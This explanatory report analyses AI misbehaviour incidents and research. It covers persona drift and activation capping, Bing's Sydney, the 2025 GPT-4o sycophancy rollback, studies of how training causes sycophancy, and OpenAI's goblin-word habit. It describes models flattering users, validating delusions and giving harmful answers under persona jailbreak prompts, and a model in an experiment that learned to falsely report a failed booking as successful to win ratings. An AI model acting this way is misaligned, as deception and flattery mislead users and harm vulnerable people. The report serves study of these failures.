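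To find a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to character, the researchers collected 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and leviathan. They wrote five system prompts for each role and asked the model the same 240 questions under each prompt, for 1,200 answers per role. Another AI model filtered out answers that were not in character. The researchers then averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get one point for each role, and did the same for the model's ordinary behaviour.

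The researchers then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters to professional ones, and the ordinary assistant was close to the professional extreme. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the assistant's point minus the average of the role points. A model's position on the axis is a single number, the projection of its activations onto that direction.

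To test whether the axis affects behavior, Lu and colleagues added a multiple of it to the activations while the model wrote. Pushing the models away from the assistant end made them more likely to abandon their identity. Qwen, told to play a debugger and asked its name, normally replied that it was Qwen. After the push, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger pushes often produced mystical, theatrical prose. In models that had only been pretrained, pushing towards the assistant end produced more self-descriptions as therapists and consultants and fewer religious ones. Lu and colleagues concluded that the assistant is built largely out of helpful human types that the model learned in pretraining. This supports the part of the fiction account that traces a chatbot's character to pretraining, but it doesn't show that stories about AI supply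 the hostile alternative.

The researchers then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 on each of four subjects. Coding and writing help kept the tested models near the assistant end. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about the nature of AI moved all three steadily away from it, whichever AI played the user.

The model's position on the axis depended mainly on the user's latest message, and less on the length of the conversation than one might expect. Using only the content of that message, the researchers could predict the model's next position with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77 (1 would be perfect prediction), but they could predict how far it had moved since its previous reply with an R² of only 0.10. The model tended to move away when users demanded that it confess to inner experience, accused it of hiding behind its training or disclosed emotional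 distress. Requests for checklists and technical explanations brought it back. In one conversation Qwen began as a crooked information broker, and after a run of practical questions it refused a request for help with a fake passport in half of its attempts.

The researchers assigned roles to Qwen and the other models to move them to different positions, then asked a harmful question on the second turn. Models farther from the assistant end gave harmful answers more often, though the correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives far more harmful answers. Leaving the default character seems to make bad behaviour possible without making it certain.

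#### Holding a model near its default

Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent the drift, with a method they call *activation capping*. If *h* is the model's activations at some layer, *v* is the axis and *τ* is a chosen minimum, the method replaces *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

where ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position on the axis. Suppose *v* has length 1 and the minimum is 5. A model at 7 is left alone, because the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0. A model at 3 has a difference of −2, so the formula adds 2*v* and puts it back at 5. Everything about the activations that doesn't lie along the axis stays the same.

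The main test used prompts that tell a model to adopt a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. Without protection, the three models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of these prompts, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the researchers asked the same questions plainly. Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, the two models they report, with no overall loss on four tests of general ability. The researchers chose their settings based on results from this kind of prompt, so the reduction may be smaller on new ones.

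These were short exchanges with deliberate attackers. For long conversations that go wrong without an attacker, Lu and colleagues have only case studies. In one, Qwen assured a user with worried relatives that he or she was "touching the edges of something real". In another, Llama told a lonely user that it had never met anyone like them, and later endorsed a wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the conversations with capping, the models hedged or suggested contact with other people. The replays used the original user's messages word for word, though a real user would probably have responded differently to the new answers.

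### Replications and objections

Steering has had a similar effect in at least one other setting. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) covers nine languages. Pushing a model towards the assistant end cut its rate of harmful assistance from 51.1% to 22.9%, and pushing it the other way raised the rate to 57.7%. The direction differs slightly between languages. When the researchers pushed away from the assistant, the rate was about two percentage points higher with an axis computed in the conversation's own language than with one computed in English.

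It is still unclear how special the axis is. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction as a measuring scale but does not treat it as "canonical or unique". Its experiments manipulate much smaller components of the activations, and changing some of them is enough to move a model between the assistant and a role-played character. The results suggest that a model may separate the assistant from a role partly in the same way it separates the assistant from a story. Of the recent work, this comes closest to Karnofsky's guess, but it concerns how models represent characters and doesn't test what any chatbot read in training.

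The most serious challenge comes from *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which studied long programming sessions. The researchers copied the transcript of a real session with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at 12 points and asked 23 models an unrelated personal question at each, such as which programming language they liked best. A chatbot in a new conversation usually says it has no preferences, but after the transcript many models named a favourite. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how much the answers sounded like the standard assistant, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower after the transcript than after meaningless filler of the same length.

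The experiment is useful here because its filler separates the effect of length from that of content, and length alone did not produce the change. Across a larger set of 57 sessions, the change was already present at the first checkpoint and shrank slightly afterwards, which counts against a simple account of slow erosion. All 23 models were continuing a transcript written by Claude, so Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they may be measuring how readily a model adopts another's manner, which again looks like imitation.

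Ding and colleagues also found drift in coding, where Lu and colleagues had found little. Both results can be right, because one study measured activations and the other measured how a model answers personal questions. But when Ding and colleagues steered a model along one axis, its answers did not return to normal, so at least some drift in tone lies outside that axis. The size of their effect is also uncertain, because five AI judges disagreed about the larger set of sessions, including whether the answers had become more or less assistant-like on average. The drift they found, such as a chatbot saying it likes Python, is also much milder than threatening users.

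### Did drift produce Sydney?

Groups using different methods have now established that both open and commercial models leave their default character in some conversations. Whether they do depends largely on the content of the conversation. Lu and colleagues have shown experimentally that this drift can cause harmful compliance with persona prompts, since the rate rises when they push a model away from the assistant persona and falls when they hold it close. The effect also appears in several model families and nine languages, which brings it close to a general mechanism. However, the stated conditions don't yet predict what a drifted model will do, including whether it will take on an angelic or a demonic persona.

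It is unclear whether this is what happened to Bing, and the resemblance is only partial. Users who confronted Bing about its hidden rules sent the sort of message that moves other models away from their default persona, and Llama's declaration of a special bond recalls Bing's declarations of love. The hostility is harder to match, because Qwen and Llama went wrong in the long case studies by agreeing with vulnerable people, whereas Sydney started arguments with people who wanted cinema times. None of the case studies includes a threat against the user, which was the most notorious part of Sydney's behaviour. Lu and colleagues also point out that none of their three models is a frontier model.

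Microsoft never released the model, so outsiders can't compute an axis for it or replay its conversations. With the original weights and logs, if Microsoft or OpenAI kept them, an investigator could fairly easily rerun the hostile conversations many times, separately testing the effects of removing the early turns, rewriting the user's messages politely and removing the web pages that Bing had retrieved. The web pages need a separate test because in some of Hubinger's examples Bing had apparently found what the user had posted about it online. Running the same conversations on a version of the model with more RLHF would test the conjecture about skipped training.

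The logs might be enough to settle part of the question without a new experiment. The cap could not affect the first five turns of a conversation. If hostile replies in those turns became rarer after 17 February 2023, something other than the cap must have been responsible. If they stayed as common, and the rate per turn before the cap had been much higher later in long sessions, Microsoft's emphasis on length would be much better supported.

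The tests in India and Indonesia could also help. According to Parakhin, the first version there ran on Microsoft's own Turing-Megatron model, which Microsoft replaced in stages, ending with OpenAI's best model. If testers complained about the same character while Turing-Megatron was in use, that would be strong evidence against any explanation that depends on OpenAI's model, including Hubinger's. The cause would more likely be something the versions shared, perhaps the dialogue data or the instructions. An investigator would only need to know which model the testers were using when they complained.

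## Training on user approval: the GPT-4o sycophancy rollback, 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, that made the chatbot agree with users too readily. The rollout finished the next day, and users soon complained about unearned praise. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted an example on his blog in which someone proposed a joke business selling excrement on a stick and ChatGPT called the idea "genius". OpenAI admitted that the new version had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

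OpenAI monitored the update for two days, edited the system prompt late on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It didn't publish the edit. Willison guessed that OpenAI had deleted an instruction to "match the user's vibe", and chose to believe this because OpenAI hadn't denied it.

### OpenAI's two explanations

OpenAI had published its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, by 30 April. In it, the company said that it had adjusted the model's default personality and had "focused too much on short-term feedback", without accounting for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It did not say which feedback had caused the sycophancy or how heavily that feedback had been weighted. Willison called the post "relatively thin".

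The second post, on 2 May, was much more specific, and Willison compared it to a good postmortem of an outage. OpenAI said it tests many small adjustments separately, then combines them into one model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on a person's earlier conversations) and fresher data, among others. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

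OpenAI called this an "early assessment". It did not publish the reward weights or a measurement of how much more sycophantic the model had become, and it did not report retraining the model with one of the changes left out.

The posts also don't make clear what was new. The first describes thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of how OpenAI teaches its models, while the second says that the April update added a reward signal based on them. Willison was surprised that the company seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. Both posts can be right if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in training some other way, but it didn't describe one.

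### How small changes add up

The proposed cause is easy to write as a formula. Let *w* be the weight on users' approval, with the rest of the weight on the primary signal. The combined reward for a reply is

*R* = (1 − *w*) × primary + *w* × approval

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, the honest reply's total is 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering reply's is 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The flattering reply therefore scores higher when *w* is above 1/3. If *w* starts at zero and each of three changes adds 0.12, the honest reply still scores higher after two changes, when *w* is 0.24, but the flattering reply scores higher after the third, when *w* is 0.36.

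Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, so training doesn't simply pick the reply with the highest reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a standard idealisation of this process. Training multiplies the probability of each reply by *e*^(*βR*), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here *R* is the reply's reward and *β* measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose the model flatters 20% of the time before this stage and *β* is 10.

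| Approval weight *w* | Honest reply's reward | Flattering reply's reward | Share of flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 3.3% |
| 0.12 | 0.764 | 0.636 | 6.5% |
| 0.24 | 0.728 | 0.672 | 12.5% |
| 0.36 | 0.692 | 0.708 | 22.7% |

On these assumptions, the first change doubles the amount of flattery, and each later change nearly doubles it again. The 1/3 threshold is only the point where training switches from reducing flattery below its starting rate to increasing it. A developer could have noticed the problem after one change by testing for sycophancy, but without a test might have seen all three changes as improvements.

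The example also shows why looking for a single cause might be a mistake. Removing any one of the three changes lowers the share from 22.7% to 12.5%, so each looks equally responsible.

The formula fits the added reward signal in OpenAI's account better than it fits memory or fresher data. Adding a signal dilutes the others, as in the example, but memory changes what the model reads before it answers, and fresher data changes what it learns from. OpenAI didn't explain how either would weaken a reward signal.

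### Why the launch tests missed it

The new version generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's, and these users seemed to like it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

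An A/B test is a particularly poor check on a model that has learned to flatter users. OpenAI's tests look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on thumbs ratings. If that training had taught the model to get higher ratings through flattery, the flattery would have raised its ratings in the A/B test too. OpenAI should therefore have expected roughly the same good result whether or not the update had gone wrong.

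The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four said that the winning version, called HH internally, made users more likely to come back every day. The Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, thought that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate people in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

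OpenAI's own account is milder. It said that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. The newspaper places the Slack channel before the launch but doesn't date it. If that order is right, somebody had identified the problem by name before the launch, but the company had no measurement of it to weigh against the A/B results.

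OpenAI could have used an existing sycophancy test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and in 2023 researchers there published a set of tests, with code, that they had already run on GPT-4.

### What researchers knew before the update

Those tests come from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which examined five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five tailored their answers to the user. For example, they praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often backed down. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

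To find out whether human raters encouraged sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of responses from a public dataset in which a person had chosen the better of each pair. GPT-4 compared the two responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and a statistical model used those comparisons to predict the person's choice. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors. Raters also favored truthfulness, and no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6%.

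The researchers then examined the effect of optimising for such preferences. Anthropic had trained Claude 2 with a *preference model*, which predicts how much raters would like an answer. As reinforcement learning went on, Claude 2's feedback became more biased towards what users wanted to hear, and it repeated users' mistakes more often. But when another Anthropic model wrote up to 32 answers and the preference model picked the best, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed.

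The raters in that research were mostly paid workers judging conversations they had not taken part in, whereas a thumbs-up comes from the person the chatbot has just flattered. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, five months before OpenAI's update. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had been through safety training, and had other language models play its users and rate its replies. They kept retraining the model on those ratings until the ratings stopped improving.

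In one setting the model tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user could not see. Users rated it poorly when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. This is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. In therapy-like conversations the model learned to encourage harmful habits if the user wanted encouragement. Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such answers, it still gave them to those users, whom it could recognise from details about their character, and treated the others normally.

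A developer that looked only at average ratings might miss harm on that scale. Standard tests might miss it too, since the manipulative models often scored no worse on published sycophancy and toxicity tests than they had before training. OpenAI's promise to add a sycophancy test was sensible, but a chatbot could pass a test of whether it agrees with mistaken facts and still tell one user in fifty what that user most wants to hear.

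Williams and colleagues invented the vulnerable users, giving them traits such as gullibility and dependence on the chatbot, so the 2% figure does not measure how common such people are. But the experiments showed that ratings alone can push a safety-trained model into behaviour much worse than anything OpenAI described. The researchers used a training method suited to thumbs ratings, and got similar results with another method in preliminary experiments.

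### When approval training amplifies agreement

Neither of those papers gives a rule for when training will increase sycophancy and when it will reduce it. Shapira and colleagues derive one. They consider a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief. Let *p* be the probability that the model agrees with the user before reinforcement learning. Let *m*₁ be the average of *e*^(*βr*) over its agreeing replies, where *r* is the learned reward, *m*₀ the same average over its correcting replies, and *Z* the average over all replies. Training changes the probability of agreement by

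*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*

In the table's last row, *p* is 0.2, and the formula gives a 2.7-percentage-point increase in flattery, from 20% to 22.7%.

Training amplifies agreement with false beliefs when replies that agree score better than replies that don't. If the model never agrees with a false belief, *p* is zero and there is nothing to amplify. Under light training, only the average reward of each group matters. Under heavy training, the highest-scoring replies in each group matter most, because the weight on a reply grows exponentially with its reward. The same reward might therefore increase sycophancy under light training and reduce it under heavy training, or the reverse.

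Shapira and colleagues also work out what kind of human preference produces a reward that favours agreement. The reward favours agreement when the average of the log-odds, ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), is positive, where *q* is the chance that a rater prefers a particular agreeing reply to a particular correction. This can happen even if raters choose the agreeing reply less than half the time, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose that raters prefer nine in ten agreeing replies 60% of the time, and prefer the tenth, which endorses something dangerous, 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54.1% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.405 + 0.1 × (−4.595), or about −0.09. The learned reward therefore slightly favours correcting the user, because a few strong preferences against agreement can outweigh many mild preferences for it. A thumbs rating carries less of this information, since an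 irritated user and a horrified one both press thumbs-down.

The proofs assume unlimited comparison data and a training process that finds the exact optimum, which no developer has. Shapira and colleagues therefore tested the predictions on public models. For each prompt containing a user's mistaken view, they generated 64 replies under an instruction to agree and 64 under an instruction to correct the user, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a different language model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies to choose from increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as predicted.

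The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the first measurement. The two instructions might also have produced different styles, such as more confident or encouraging prose, and the reward models may have scored replies higher for their style. The second test is less vulnerable to this problem because its replies came from a model without those instructions, though the researchers had used the first measurement to sort the prompts.

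The reward discouraged sycophancy on most of these prompts, so the overall effect of training depends on the mix of prompts and on how strongly each reward favors or discourages sycophancy. In the one case where Shapira and colleagues compared a model before and after full reinforcement learning, the model became more sycophantic.

Their explanation for why raters reward agreement is directly relevant to thumbs ratings. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because someone who shares a misconception will tend to prefer an answer that repeats it. They did not test this. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), provides some indirect support. It measures how often people preferred the more agreeable of two responses, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.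 For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the difference was 23.4 percentage points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on answers to their own prompts, 3.4 points among the crowdworkers who had rated responses for Anthropic, and −2.3 points in a dataset designed to study diverse values across five countries. The three datasets differ in other ways, including the models that wrote the responses, so this evidence is only suggestive.

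Across all types of claim, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people only modestly preferred the more agreeable response, by 10.6 points among the crowdworkers, 8.6 on Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in the five-country data. The preference was often strongest when the user was right and agreement was appropriate. They take this as evidence against the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because people like flattery.

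### Sycophancy that was already there

The strongest challenge to the usual explanation comes from *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), which tested models at each stage of training, using three model families whose developers had released the intermediate versions. It measured whether a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, whether it adopted the user's opinions, and whether it protected the user's self-image when giving advice. The last of these is the closest to what GPT-4o did in April 2025.

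In all nine combinations of model and test, the model's sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning alone was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Three of those four were in OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, so the table shows the model family in which preference training looks worst. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

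| Test, on OLMo 3 7B | Pretraining only | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Adopts the user's opinions | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Protects the user's self-image | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning produced by far the largest rise on the self-image test. The final jump in opinion-matching followed a further stage of reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, which involves no human approval. Yang and colleagues also searched the training data for text that activated an internal direction associated with sycophancy, and found that the datasets that activated it most were all for supervised fine-tuning. They describe this result as suggestive rather than causal.

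Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain part of the disagreement between such studies. They gave 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and separately measured how firmly the model held its answer and how far the suggestion moved that firmness, which earlier researchers had combined. Firmness is the logarithm of the ratio between the model's probability for its own answer and its probability for the suggested one. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7 and the suggested wrong one 0.1, its firmness is ln 7, or 1.95, and a suggestion that lowers it by 1.4 does not change the answer. The same reduction would change an answer held at 0.5 against 0.3, where the firmness is only 0.51. Training after pretraining tends to make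 models firmer, so a finished model may change its answer less often than its predecessor while giving the user's opinion just as much weight.

Yao and colleagues found that two sycophantic behaviours had different origins. Every purely pretrained model they tested deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor's claim than to an unreliable person's. The habit of giving up a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from pretrained models but present in every version that had gone through later training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), which follows 30 families of models through 741 saved versions, cites a finding that one open model began to follow suggested answers within the first few billion words or word fragments of pretraining.

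This conflicts with OpenAI's explanation less than it seems to, because Yang and colleagues ask where a model's general level of sycophancy comes from, whereas OpenAI had to explain why ChatGPT became more sycophantic within two days. Pretraining could have given GPT-4o most of its tendency to flatter without explaining the change, since OpenAI's updates keep the pretrained model and redo the later stages. But those stages include supervised fine-tuning, and if an already flattering version of GPT-4o had written some of the example answers, imitation could have contributed to the April change even without thumbs ratings. Fresher data could also have contributed. Yang and colleagues' models had no reward based on thumbs ratings, so their results can't rule out that reward as a cause.

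### Which change was responsible?

The rollback reversed at least three changes that OpenAI named and others that it didn't, so it couldn't show which one caused the sycophancy. By the standards used for other incidents in this report, the thumbs reward is a named cause, though OpenAI was unusually careful to describe it as only one of several possible contributors. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite. They report that teams examined the ingredients of HH and "discovered the culprit", namely too much weight on exchanges that users had liked, but they don't say how the teams established this. OpenAI may have run an internal experiment, but neither the newspaper nor OpenAI's two posts describe one.

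Researchers now also cite OpenAI's account in support of the mechanism. Shapira and colleagues reasonably mention it as consistent with their theory, but using the theory to confirm the account would count the same unpublished evidence twice.

The rollback is evidence that the thumbs reward was not the only cause of ChatGPT's sycophancy. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had posted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the newspaper counts GG among them. If that is right and the April update introduced the new reward, GG became sycophantic without it. The newspaper reports that OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI does not mention any sycophancy in GG in its posts, and in the first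 it says that people were now using a version "with more balanced behavior".

Memory has become a more plausible contributor since 2025. OpenAI wrote that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-4o, with messages designed to draw out unwarranted agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of such agreement in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of the model involved in April. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The profiles were synthetic, and a long conversation between the profile and the message weakened the effect, so the experiment doesn't show how much ChatGPT's memory contributed to the April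 incident.

OpenAI is better placed than anyone else to settle the question, and may already have some of the models it needs for an ablation. It tested its adjustments separately before combining them. If it kept those models, it could run a sycophancy test on each to see what each change did alone. To find out whether the changes were worse in combination, it would also have to train versions of the update that each left out one change, and repeat the training often enough to separate the effect from chance. Testing every combination of the three changes that OpenAI named would take eight models. If the versions without the thumbs reward flattered users as much as HH did, that reward, the cause OpenAI most suspects, would look less likely, unless another change had caused the flattery in its absence.

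### Whether the lesson held

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to announce even subtle updates. It also said it would rely more heavily on long-term user satisfaction. This measure may reduce the incentive to please people in the moment, but it still measures whether users are pleased, and a user who has come to depend on a flattering chatbot might report being satisfied for months.

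The rollback did not end the wider problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and reported that it acted as an echo chamber for some users throughout the spring and summer of 2025. HH was in general use for only a few days, so it can't explain a pattern that lasted months. The cases don't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis rather than just being in use during one.

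In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, according to the same investigation. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and Common Sense Media, an organisation that reviews technology for families, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

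Models from different developers now vary widely in how often they agree with users inappropriately. On Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test, before they added any profile, the rate ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across 14 models, with some of Anthropic's Claude models near the bottom of the range. Another AI model graded the responses and matched human judgments on about 92% of the examples the researchers checked. The messages were artificial and deliberately difficult, so these figures don't estimate how often people encounter the problem. But a gap this wide suggests that developers' choices matter a great deal, whatever pretraining contributes.

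Replacing human raters with AI judges, which Shapira and colleagues suggest as a way to avoid human bias, carries a similar risk. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate" users' views. The researchers then trained one copy of a small Meta model with an AI judge that followed these instructions, and another with instructions favouring the opposite. The first copy agreed inappropriately 6 percentage points more often. The average difference was 3 points across 20 values that the researchers had picked because they seemed likely to cause trouble. Among 20 values picked at random, the difference was positive for some and negative for others.

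Commercial pressure also returned quickly. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. By mid-October 2025 Altman was ready to make ChatGPT friendlier again, and customers could choose its personality. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

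## A reward that spread beyond its setting: OpenAI's goblin investigation, 2026

ChatGPT users could choose a personality called Nerdy, which OpenAI had trained to be playful and passionate about knowledge. In April 2026 OpenAI blamed that training for its models' habit of comparing things to goblins, which had grown over several generations. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes an answer that included the explanation "because ovens are filthy little goblins".

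The habit was harmless, but OpenAI's account of it is one of the few that show how a developer traced a symptom to a particular reward signal. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI had named a likely signal but published no measurement of it.

Users noticed the goblin habit before OpenAI explained it. In a Hacker News post, *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, one user complained that the word "goblin" now appeared in more than half of their conversations, in phrases such as "legal goblins". Readers then found an instruction about goblins in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* reported that the code included what looked like the whole system prompt for GPT-5.5, which banned mentions of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. Wired reported the ban on 28 April, and OpenAI published its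 postmortem, *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the next day.

### From the symptom to the reward

OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time. It has never published the share of answers that contained either word, so outsiders can't tell how common the habit was.

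The words became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI broke the mentions down by personality. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of all the other personalities combined. Part of the difference could have come from Nerdy's system prompt, which included the instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

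To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI used Codex to compare answers the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without creature words. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were or how much higher the scores were. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with higher scores for creature words in 16 of them, and a fair coin lands heads at least 16 times in 21 tosses only about 1.3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, unless the datasets overlapped heavily or OpenAI checked many reward signals and reported the most suspicious one.

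It is less clear what the signal was rewarding. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably jokier in other ways too, so the signal may have been rewarding the jokes rather than the goblins. OpenAI writes in one place that it gave high rewards "for metaphors with creatures", and in another that it rewarded a playful style in which some examples happened to contain creature words. OpenAI could test which it was by replacing "little goblin" with "little nuisance" in the same answers and scoring them again, which wouldn't require training a model.

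Mother Jones described the rewards as rankings by human evaluators, but OpenAI did not say whether people or another model did the scoring.

### How the habit left its setting

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model was working under the Nerdy prompt, but goblin mentions also appeared without that prompt. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. If, for illustration, the rate under the Nerdy prompt rose from 1% of answers to 4%, the same proportional rise would take a rate of 0.05% without the prompt to 0.2%, and far fewer people would notice it.

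An equal proportional increase in both conditions makes sense if the model learned to say "goblin" more often in general, and not only when it was being nerdy. A language model gives each possible next word a score, then turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount *δ* to a rare word's score multiplies its probability by roughly *e*^*δ*, whatever the prompt. With *δ* = 1.39, the word becomes about four times as likely in both conditions.

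However, some other reward that favoured goblins under every prompt would produce the same parallel rise. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training. This is the simpler explanation, because OpenAI had already found a reward that favoured the words.

The spread was also much less even in the finished product. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports, from OpenAI's chart, that mentions rose 3,881% in the Nerdy personality between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, about a fortyfold increase. They rose 737% in Quirky and 265% in Friendly, and fell in Efficient and Professional. These figures compare two different models, each under several system prompts, so they don't contradict the measurements OpenAI took during training. They suggest that a sober system prompt can hide a habit the model has learned.

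OpenAI thinks a feedback loop then strengthened the habit:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. The developer reuses some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model trained to imitate them uses the word more readily still.

If each round of the loop doubles a word's frequency, a word that starts in one answer in 1,000 will appear in one in 125 after three rounds, even if the developer never increases the reward. The loop can also continue after the developer removes the reward if the old examples stay in the training data, because the model will still learn the word from them.

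OpenAI does not explain how goblins first got into the rewarded answers. It says the pattern may have begun before GPT-5.1, and the loop would have worked equally well on some other word.

### The GPT-5.5 observation

OpenAI never launched GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, but the model still used creature words more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

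This is the best evidence for the loop, which predicts that a model can inherit the habit without the personality. It also shows that the habit can appear without the Nerdy prompt. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may have been acting on the new model directly. If so, GPT-5.5 would have picked up the habit even from clean examples. OpenAI doesn't say whether it used the reward in training GPT-5.5, what share of the examples contained the words, or whether earlier models had written those examples.

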